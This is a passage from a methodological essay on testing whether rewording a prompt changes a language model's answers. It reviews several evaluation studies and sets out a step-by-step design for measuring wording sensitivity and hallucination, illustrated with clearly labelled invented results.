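Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust, because irrelevant roles affected them more. That fits the medical column, but the test also found no effect in 22 of the 28 cases where they expected one. These models may have ignored the roles, or their answers may have varied so much that k answers were too few to reveal a change. The paper doesn't report the value of k, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right. The instructions also changed the model's role rather than rewording the prompt, so the results don't show how often a paraphrase would have an effect.

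The effect sizes are hard to interpret without the p-values because ω, like the divergence between verdicts, is above zero by chance alone, by an amount that depends on the model and the sample. For GPT-4, ω was between 0.20 and 0.25 for the medical roles and 0.27 for the child, none of them significant, and 0.32 for the comedian. For Gemma 2 9B as a nurse, an ω of 0.24 was significant.

The choice of embedding model matters even more. In a test of several embedding models, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002, but all four did with each of three other models. For the doctor role, switching from ada-002 to one of these three lowered ω from 0.21 to 0.07, yet the p-value dropped below 0.001. The distance measure also matters, since all the medical roles had significant effects with three of the six measures tested.

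Rauba and colleagues warn that a non-significant result shows only that the chosen similarity measure detected no change in meaning. The two prompts may still have different answer distributions. Even a complete reversal could go undetected if the embedding model places opposite verdicts close together or if the sample is small.

### When harmless rewordings also change the answers

Large samples cause the opposite problem. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, allowing only yes or no as an answer. They collected 168,700 answers to each of two versions of the question. The share of "yes" answers was 87.0% for one version and 94.8% for the other, with a p-value of practically zero. In the paper's introduction, the versions differ only in the dots in "R.A.", but a figure caption also changes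 "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not account for the whole difference.

In either case, a strict test is too sensitive for language models. Almost any edit to a prompt shifts the token probabilities a little, so with enough answers the test will almost always reject the null hypothesis of identical distributions. Acharyya and colleagues call such results statistically significant but not operationally significant: the difference is real, but the user has no reason to care about it.

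Their solution is a composite null hypothesis, which allows for a range of distributions instead of just one. The user supplies a collection of questions that should count as equivalent. If P₀ is the set of "yes" probabilities that these questions produce, and p′ is the probability for a new question, the hypotheses are

H₀: p′ is in P₀, and H₁: p′ is not in P₀.

Nobody knows P₀ in advance, so the program samples m of the equivalent questions, collects r answers to each, and estimates their probabilities. It does the same for the new question, then finds the distance to the nearest estimate:

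T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|.

The test rejects the null hypothesis if T is greater than a threshold, ε. Suppose five equivalent wordings of the tramway question have 58%, 61%, 66%, 70% and 74% of answers in favor, and the threshold is five percentage points. A new wording with 78% in favor is four points from the nearest of these, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis. A wording with 45% is 13 points from the nearest, so the test rejects it.

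Adding more equivalent questions covers the range better, but it also makes it more likely that one estimate will be close to the new one by chance, which can hide a real difference. The number of answers per question therefore has to grow faster than the square of the number of questions.

Acharyya and colleagues tested this with equivalent questions that varied Fisher's name and title, and allowed "biostatistician" in place of "statistician". The dots in "R.A." caused far fewer rejections with their test than with a strict one. Their test still detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist" and, with enough answers, a change to "geneticist".

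The experiment used more than 20 million answers, which cost about $200 and took about 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Even so, the guarantee against false alarms may not hold. The theorem limits the rate of false alarms to a sum that includes 2m/√r, where m is the number of questions and r is the number of answers to each. In one example with 26 questions and 192,307 answers to each, this term alone is 0.119, above the intended limit of 0.1. The true rate could be much lower, because the theorem gives only an upper bound.

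The composite test works only for yes-or-no answers. Acharyya and colleagues used a strict test in a separate experiment with free text from Gemma 2 2B, but it too often treated "RA" and "R.A." as different. They leave a composite test for free text to future work.

The right null hypothesis depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. A composite one suits a test of whether a new fact or a role changes the answers more than rewording does. But it allows for the variation that rewording causes, so an evaluator who wants to measure that variation would do better to keep the strict null hypothesis and report the size of the difference with its margin of error. Readers can then see whether a significant effect is large enough to matter.

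### Rewording as a baseline

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. The model changed 14.1% of its answers when they only paraphrased one sentence in each question, and the two rates didn't differ significantly. Without the paraphrases as a baseline, an evaluator could easily mistake the first rate for evidence of gender bias.

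One proposed method is to compare the edit of interest with paraphrases that change about as many tokens, then test whether the edit has a larger effect. When this method was applied to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. At the 0.05 level, about six would be significant by chance if the edits and paraphrases had equal effects. The method did find clear gender bias in a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies, so it can detect a real effect.

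### Many comparisons

An evaluator who compares the original tramway question with each of 20 rewordings runs 20 tests. If no rewording has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The evaluator might then report a wording as harmful when its result was due to chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0025. With ten answers per wording, the difference between splits of 8/2 and 2/8 is then no longer significant, but the difference between 9/1 and 1/9 still is. Comparing all 21 wordings with one another takes 210 tests and lowers the threshold to 0.00024, so the difference between 9/1 and 1/9 is no longer significant either.

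Rauba and colleagues recommend this correction and suggest collecting more answers to make up for it. By their formula, running 20 tests requires about 1.9 times as many answers per wording as running one. They mention no correction for their own table of 72 tests, which covers nine models in eight roles. Correcting for 72 tests would lower the threshold to 0.0007, and at most two of the 18 significant results would remain, those for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B as comedians. Because the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (1 + B), where B is the number of shuffles, reaching that threshold takes at least 1,439 shuffles.

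A single test is enough to tell whether wording matters at all. The evaluator can shuffle the answers among all the wordings and use the Jensen-Shannon divergence across the whole set as the test statistic. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but a significant result doesn't identify which wording is responsible.

### Why thousands of answers can be a small sample

Evaluators usually want to draw conclusions about a kind of question, so the number of questions matters more than the number of answers. Suppose an evaluator asks a model about 20 town projects in two wordings and collects ten answers per project in each wording. For 17 projects, the answers split into five favorable and five unfavorable under both wordings. For the other three, all ten answers are favorable under wording A and unfavorable under wording B. The pooled counts are 115 favorable and 85 unfavorable for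 wording A, and the reverse for wording B. A permutation test that shuffles all 400 answers gives a p-value of about 0.004, which seems to show that wording B makes the model less favorable to projects in general, even though the whole difference comes from three projects.

But only three of the 20 questions changed. To test whether the pattern extends to new questions, the evaluator should keep each question's answers together and swap the labels A and B for the whole question. The 17 unchanged questions give the same result either way. The other three all moved in the same direction, which would happen in 2 of the 8 possible combinations of swaps, so the p-value is 0.25. The wording clearly affects those three questions, but the data provide little evidence that it would affect new ones.

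Collecting 1,000 answers per question wouldn't change this. The Gemini experiment had the same limitation, with only four questions of each kind. Yang, Levy and colleagues avoid it in their tests of divergence. For each question, they calculate the difference between the effect of the edit and the effect of the paraphrase, then test the average of those differences. The same reasoning applies to wordings if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about rewording in general, since many answers to two wordings are still a sample of only two wordings.

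### Comparing answers by eye

Many people compare prompts by reading a few answers instead of using statistics. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. Many looked at only five to ten outputs per prompt, and they found it hard to tell whether a difference between prompts was real or due to chance.

Reif and colleagues then built GROVE, which displays many outputs as a graph. Each output is a path from word to word, and paths merge where outputs use the same or similar words. In three online studies, participants pretended to be game designers writing prompts for descriptions of monsters and places. Each participant used both the graph and a plain list.

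| Task | Participants compared | More accurate display |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more varied of two sets of outputs | 36 | Graph, by 12 percentage points |
| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 26 | List, by 6 points |
| Find differences between two prompts, with 20 outputs each | 40 | List, by 10 points |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the comparison for the second task leaves out the 18 of 44 participants who didn't complete both displays, so that result is less certain. The graph also worked best for fairly short outputs with a similar structure, and became unreadable for very different stories about Seattle. Long answers about a tramway could have the same problem.

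The results suggest using a graph to judge how varied the answers are and a list to find out what differs between them. They don't show that people can tell when a difference is due to chance, because in the third task Reif and colleagues scored participants against the 40 outputs on display, not against what the prompts would produce in the long run. If a monster's name appeared in 12 of 20 outputs for one prompt and 8 of 20 for the other, the correct answer was that it appeared more often for the first prompt. A permutation test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.34, so a new set of outputs could easily reverse the order.

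## How should a comparison be set up?

Many choices in a comparison can change the measured spread, so an evaluator should make them in a fixed order and before seeing any results. The steps are to define hallucination, choose the tasks, write and check the rewordings, fix the model's settings, collect the answers, code them, verify their facts, and report the results.

### Define hallucination before collecting answers

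The evaluator defines hallucination before seeing the results, because someone who chose a definition afterward could pick whichever one gave the expected result. For the tramway question, a written rule might count a claim as a hallucination if the answer states it without hedging and it is either false or cites a source that nobody can find. A verdict never counts as a hallucination under this rule.

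The evaluator must also decide how to treat hedged claims and replies such as "I don't know". Kim and colleagues recommend reporting them separately. The seven uncertainty-based detectors they tested gave their highest average hallucination score, 0.61, to questions that the model never answered correctly but on which it expressed uncertainty at least once. The average was 0.54 for persistent errors and 0.43 for wording-dependent ones. So a detector can look successful partly because it flags answers that already warn the reader.

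### Choose tasks and controls

Most of the tasks should be the kind the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about, such as policy questions for towns. The rest should be control tasks, where the evaluator knows more about what a good answer looks like. Without them, it would be hard to tell whether a wide spread came from fabrication or from a finely balanced question.

| Control task | Example | What it would reveal |
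|---|---|---|
| Question with a known answer | In what year did this city open its first tramway? | Whether the model's unstable answers are wrong more often than its stable ones |
| Open-ended task rich in checkable facts | Explain how tramways get their power | Whether spread goes with false claims when there is no verdict to vary |
| Question about an invented entity | What did the 1998 Velmora tramway trial find? | Whether the model fabricates, and whether its fabrications change with the wording |
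| Subjective question that people also answer | Should a small town spend more on trams or on buses? | Whether people's answers shift with the wording too |

Questions about invented entities need no answer key. If a question asks what a made-up "Velmora trial" found, any specific finding the model reports is false, and the evaluator only has to check that no such trial exists. If a model's answers vary widely across rewordings of these questions but hardly at all across rewordings of questions with known answers, spread is probably detecting fabrication in that model. If the model reports the same invented findings under every wording, spread will miss at least some of its fabrications.

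Human answers show how much variation is normal. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) reports that language models' answers to creative tasks vary far less than people's, even when the models are told to be imaginative in the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). A narrow spread on some tasks may therefore be typical of language models rather than a sign that the answer is well supported.

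The controls should resemble the main tasks in topic and answer length. Long answers have more room to differ, so comparing one-word dates with page-long recommendations would partly reflect differences in length.

### Write and check the rewordings

A language model can write the rewordings, but it should be a different model from the one under test. To avoid bias, *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to write the paraphrases and tested nine other models. The researchers requested five kinds of change, including synonyms, different prepositions and a more formal style. Human annotators then judged 4,452 paraphrases on whether each made only the requested change, kept the meaning, and sounded natural.

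Automatic checks couldn't fully replace the annotators. Filters that used grammar rules, embeddings and similar tools matched human judgement well for formal style (F1 score of 91) but poorly for switches between active and passive voice (54). The annotators rejected more than half of the voice switches that the filter accepted. The annotators also disagreed among themselves about synonyms. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.225 for GPT-4o's synonym paraphrases and 0.161 for DeepSeek's.

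Embedding similarity alone is weak evidence that a paraphrase keeps the meaning, because a question with an added "not" might score as high as a faithful paraphrase. In *Mind the Language Gap* (2025), the average cosine similarity between paraphrases and originals was between 0.85 and 0.95. It changed little whether the researchers requested two, five or ten paraphrases at once, which suggests that requesting ten doesn't make them much less similar to the original.

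It is better to ask people directly whether two prompts call for the same task. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with three annotators per pair of prompts, whose answers agreed with a kappa of 0.78. Kappa measures only how much annotators agree with one another, so an evaluator should also report how many pairs they judged equivalent. For a subjective question, annotators can also say whether a reasonable person might answer the two versions differently, which could catch a rewording that changes "car lanes" to "all the car lanes".

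Instructions about format should stay identical across rewordings. When Haase and colleagues made minor changes to a request for uses of a plastic bottle, one change was the instruction "no titles or colons." This instruction reduced the share of unique ideas by 5.9 percentage points, apparently because models stopped using their usual formats and converged on the same short phrases.

The evaluator should also record what kind of change each rewording makes, since opposite effects can cancel out. In Chataigner and colleagues' tests on a benchmark of social bias, paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by only 0.12% overall, but formal paraphrases raised it by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. These tests all used multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show which kinds of rewording matter most for free text.

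### Check that a rewording adds no hint

A paraphrase can keep the meaning of a question and still make one answer easier to reach. For questions with known answers, the simplest precaution is to hide the answer from the model that writes the paraphrases. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) did this but still found hints in some paraphrases. One math problem mentioned five pen pals and said that the writer had stopped writing to two of them. A paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3", so the model no longer had to do the subtraction. A program can catch some of these changes by comparing the numbers in the original and the paraphrase. The numbers differed in 13 of the 400 paraphrases in that study.

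Kim and colleagues looked for hints by comparing how probable the right answer, A, is after each version of the question:

Δ = log₂ P(A | reworded question) − log₂ P(A | original question).

If rewording raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 40%, Δ is 2 bits. The values in their study were centered near zero, but a high value for a single paraphrase would be hard to interpret. The paraphrase could contain a hint, or the model could be sensitive to harmless wording, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. It seems best to use the formula to find suspicious paraphrases and then have a person read them.

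A subjective question has no right answer to put into the formula, but its wording can still favor one side. In "Is it a good idea for a town to give up car lanes for a tramway?", the phrase "give up" suggests a loss, which "replace" would not. An evaluator can show each wording to several people and ask which verdict the questioner seems to want. If most of them name the same verdict, the wording is probably leading and the evaluator should drop it.

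*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), a paper on forecasting events whose outcomes are already known, describes a similar check that rejects any phrasing pointing toward the outcome. Its paraphrases also deliberately vary in tone and in which background they emphasize. That is reasonable when the event has one fixed outcome, but a tramway question that emphasizes traffic jams may justify a different verdict from one that emphasizes struggling shops.

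### Keep tone, persona and pressure separate

Adding a persona, a hostile tone or a demand for compliance to a prompt changes the situation, not just the wording, and may give the model good reason to respond differently. These changes are worth studying, but an evaluator who mixes them with paraphrases will overstate how sensitive the model is to wording.

In Haase and colleagues' study, minor changes to the prompt left the originality of the ideas about the same, but telling a model that it was the most creative person on the planet raised it. This persona also changed the models' ranking. Grok 4.1 ranked first of twelve with it and as low as eleventh with other prompts.

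*Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of pressure on hallucination in three open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each of the 600 artificial images lacked the detail requested in the prompt, such as a legible name on a badge or a readable time on a clock, so any specific name or time was a hallucination, as with the Velmora trial. Each model received five prompts per image and gave 3,000 responses in total.

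| Level | Prompt about the badge |
|---|---|
| 1 | A yes-or-no question about whether the name is clearly visible |
| 2 | A polite request to try to transcribe the name |
| 3 | An instruction to transcribe it accurately |
| 4 | A statement that the model is required to transcribe it |
| 5 | A demand for the name immediately, without refusal or explanation |

Hallucination rates rose sharply from pressure level 1 to level 2 in all three models, but did not keep rising at every higher level. The rate fell from level 2 to level 3 for Qwen3-VL-8B, from level 3 to level 4 for Qwen2-VL-7B, and at level 5 for MiniCPM-V 2.6. Hong and colleagues suggest that strong pressure can trigger the refusals that models learn in safety training, and that the level at which this happens varies by model.

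The sharp rise at level 2 is hard to attribute to tone because the task also changes there, from a yes-or-no question to a request for a transcription, which gives the model an opportunity to invent a name. In the example prompts for clocks, levels 2 to 4 ask for the time but level 5 asks for the "name" on the clock, so pressure isn't the only difference there either.

A lower hallucination rate may not mean that a model has noticed the missing detail. In one example, a model refused the level 5 request, saying that revealing the name might compromise privacy. Under the study's rules, this counts as no hallucination, even though the reply suggests that there was a name to reveal.

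Finally, each pressure level had only one wording per type of image, so the effect of pressure can't be separated from the effect of the wording. To study pressure on the tramway question, an evaluator could write five neutral wordings and five forceful ones, all asking for the same recommendation. The differences within each group would show how much wording matters when the pressure stays the same.

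### How many wordings?

Kim and colleagues tested how many paraphrases of a question they needed to reliably label an error as persistent, wording-dependent or an expression of uncertainty. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question and compared the labels from smaller sets with those from the full set. Agreement reached a kappa of about 0.8 with about ten paraphrases. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and they report similar results for three others.

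That agreement is probably somewhat inflated, because the ten paraphrases were among the 30. The result also covers only short factual questions, and the labels depend on having a right answer. For open-ended tasks, ten paraphrases is therefore a sensible starting point but not an established minimum.

Five paraphrases per question may be too few. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models kept producing new answers to benchmark questions as the number of paraphrases rose from zero to five. Adding the paraphrases in reverse order gave nearly the same result, so the pattern didn't depend on one unusual paraphrase.

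Kim and colleagues recommend plotting such a curve for one's own data. For the tramway question, an evaluator could compute the between-prompt spread for two wordings, then three, up to ten, averaging over many random orders of the wordings. If the curve is still rising at ten, more wordings are needed. The evaluator should subtract the divergence expected by chance, because it also grows with the number of wordings. With two possible verdicts and ten answers per wording, this chance divergence is about 0.04 bits for two wordings and 0.07 bits for ten.

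The number of answers to collect per wording depends on the purpose. Haase and colleagues found that the average originality of responses settled fairly quickly, but measuring the full width of the distribution, including rare exceptional responses, took at least 50 responses per prompt. Ten answers per wording are enough to estimate average spread over many tasks, but give only a rough picture of how a model responds to any one wording.

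### Fix the settings and collect the answers

The evaluator should use the same temperature and other settings for every wording. Kim and colleagues recommend greedy decoding or a low temperature for labelling errors, but a study of within-prompt spread needs random sampling. Haase and colleagues used the providers' default settings because they match what most users get. With default settings, a comparison between models includes the effect of their different defaults, so the report should list them.

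Each answer should come from a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence it. The program should also send the wordings in random order. If it collected all the answers to one wording on Monday and all the answers to another on Friday, an update to the model in between could look like an effect of wording.

Some requests will fail. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* retried incomplete or invalid answers once and then discarded them. Refusals should have their own category, because a model may refuse more often under one wording than another, and discarding refusals would hide that difference.

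### Code the answers without sight of the wording

Before coders see the answers, the evaluator should shuffle them, hide the prompts, and remove any opening sentence that repeats the question, because coders who know which wording produced an answer may find the difference they expect. Coders can work from one standard version of the question instead of the original prompts.

In *Tone Matters*, the same invented name could receive a higher severity score simply because the prompt was more forceful. People decided whether each response was a hallucination, but GPT-4o-mini rated its severity from 1 to 5, and it saw the prompt as well as the response. The description of the highest score also mentions full compliance with "coercive prompt constraints".

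To decide whether two answers mean the same thing, the evaluator can use human coders, a model judge, or embedding similarity. Human coders are the natural standard, but at one minute per answer, one person would need 50 hours to code 3,000 answers. A model judge is much faster and can sort answers into categories, but its verdicts may depend on how the evaluator words its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports low agreement between a judge's verdicts when the researchers paraphrased the judging prompt. Embedding similarity takes less compute than a model judge, but it gives no categories and may score answers with opposite conclusions as similar.

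Wu and colleagues compared automatic measures with human judgement in *Estimating LLM Consistency*. They took 50 questions about short stories and 50 real user prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from one of three small open models. Then 2,976 people used a six-point scale to rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. At least five people rated each pair, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest.

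Of the four text-similarity measures tested, the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model, came closest to the human ratings overall, with a rank correlation of 0.75 (1 would mean the same ranking of all the pairs). The results varied a lot by model and kind of prompt.

| Model that wrote the answers | Story questions | Real user prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.68 |
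| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The correlation was lower for real prompts with every model, which is discouraging for open-ended tasks. Mistral also wrote the longest answers on average, so answer length may be part of the problem, though three models are too few to tell.

The measures did better when Wu and colleagues scored each answer by its average similarity to the other nine. The Universal Sentence Encoder's correlation with human judgments was then about 0.80, higher than semantic entropy's. A combination of 16 scores based on the model's token probabilities did about equally well and needed only one answer per prompt, but it requires access to those probabilities. The researchers conclude that automatic measures are still too imperfect to replace human evaluation. Their study used only fixed prompts, so it doesn't show how well the measures compare answers given to different wordings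 of a prompt.

A reasonable compromise is to have a model judge label every answer and two people independently label a random sample of about 300. The evaluator can then compare the judge's labels with the people's separately for each type of rewording. If the judge makes more mistakes on answers to formal prompts, for example, its errors could look like an effect of formality. Rerunning the judge on the same sample with reworded instructions would show how much its own verdicts vary.

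### A design with 3,000 answers

A full study could use 30 tasks, with ten wordings of each task and ten answers to each wording, for a total of 3,000 answers per model. Ten of the tasks could be policy questions like the tramway one, and the other 20 could be controls, five of each kind.

For the subjective controls, the evaluator could recruit 200 people and ask each all five questions in one randomly chosen wording. That would give about 20 human answers per wording. Nobody would see two versions of a question, so people couldn't adjust an answer to match an earlier one.

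After coding the verdicts, the evaluator splits the answers into checkable claims and has them verified, again without showing the checkers which prompt wording produced each claim. Models repeat claims across answers, so merging identical claims and checking each one once can save a lot of work. Each repetition should still count in the final figures, because a reader could encounter a false claim in any answer that contains it.

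A comparison should report results separately for each kind of task. For questions with known answers, Faghih and colleagues recommend reporting the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every wording, its average accuracy across wordings, and the share it answers correctly under at least one. A question that the model answers correctly under four of ten wordings counts as 0 in the first figure, 0.4 in the second and 1 in the third.

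For the other tasks, the report should give within-prompt spread, between-prompt spread and claim accuracy in separate columns. The rows below show invented results for the tramway question, where each answer contains three checkable claims.

| | Within-prompt spread | Between-prompt spread | Claims that are true | Answers with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X (invented) | 0.05 bits | 0.03 bits | 67% | 100% |
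| Model Y (invented) | 0.68 bits | 0.30 bits | 96% | 12% |

Model X recommends the tramway in 99 of its 100 answers. Every answer makes two true claims and cites the same nonexistent study of forty French towns. Its between-prompt spread comes from the single answer against the tramway and would be the same whichever wording had produced that answer, so it gives no evidence that wording matters. Model Y recommends the tramway in nine of ten answers under five of the wordings, but in only three of ten under the other five. Its between-prompt spread is well above the roughly 0.07 bits expected by chance. Twelve of its 300 claims are false, each in a different answer.

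An evaluator who measured hallucination by spread would rank Model X as far more trustworthy than Model Y, although every Model X answer contains a fabrication. Model Y's facts are mostly correct, but a town council shouldn't rely on its recommendation, because rewording the prompt could easily have reversed it. Averaging the columns into a single score would hide both problems.

To test whether spread predicts false claims, the evaluator can check whether the tasks with the widest spread also have the most false claims. The evaluator should compare only tasks of the same kind. Questions about invented entities might have both a wide spread and many false claims, which would create a correlation across all 30 tasks even if spread did not predict false claims on policy questions. Ten policy questions allow only a rough estimate, so a study designed for this test should use more tasks and fewer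 answers to each.

The report should also include the exact prompts, the model versions and settings, the dates, the agreement between coders, and the full set of answers. Other researchers could then recompute the spread with a different measure, or find a flaw in a rewording that the annotators missed. For example, if people's answers to the control questions shifted between wordings as much as Model Y's did, researchers would need to recheck the rewordings before attributing the shift to the model.
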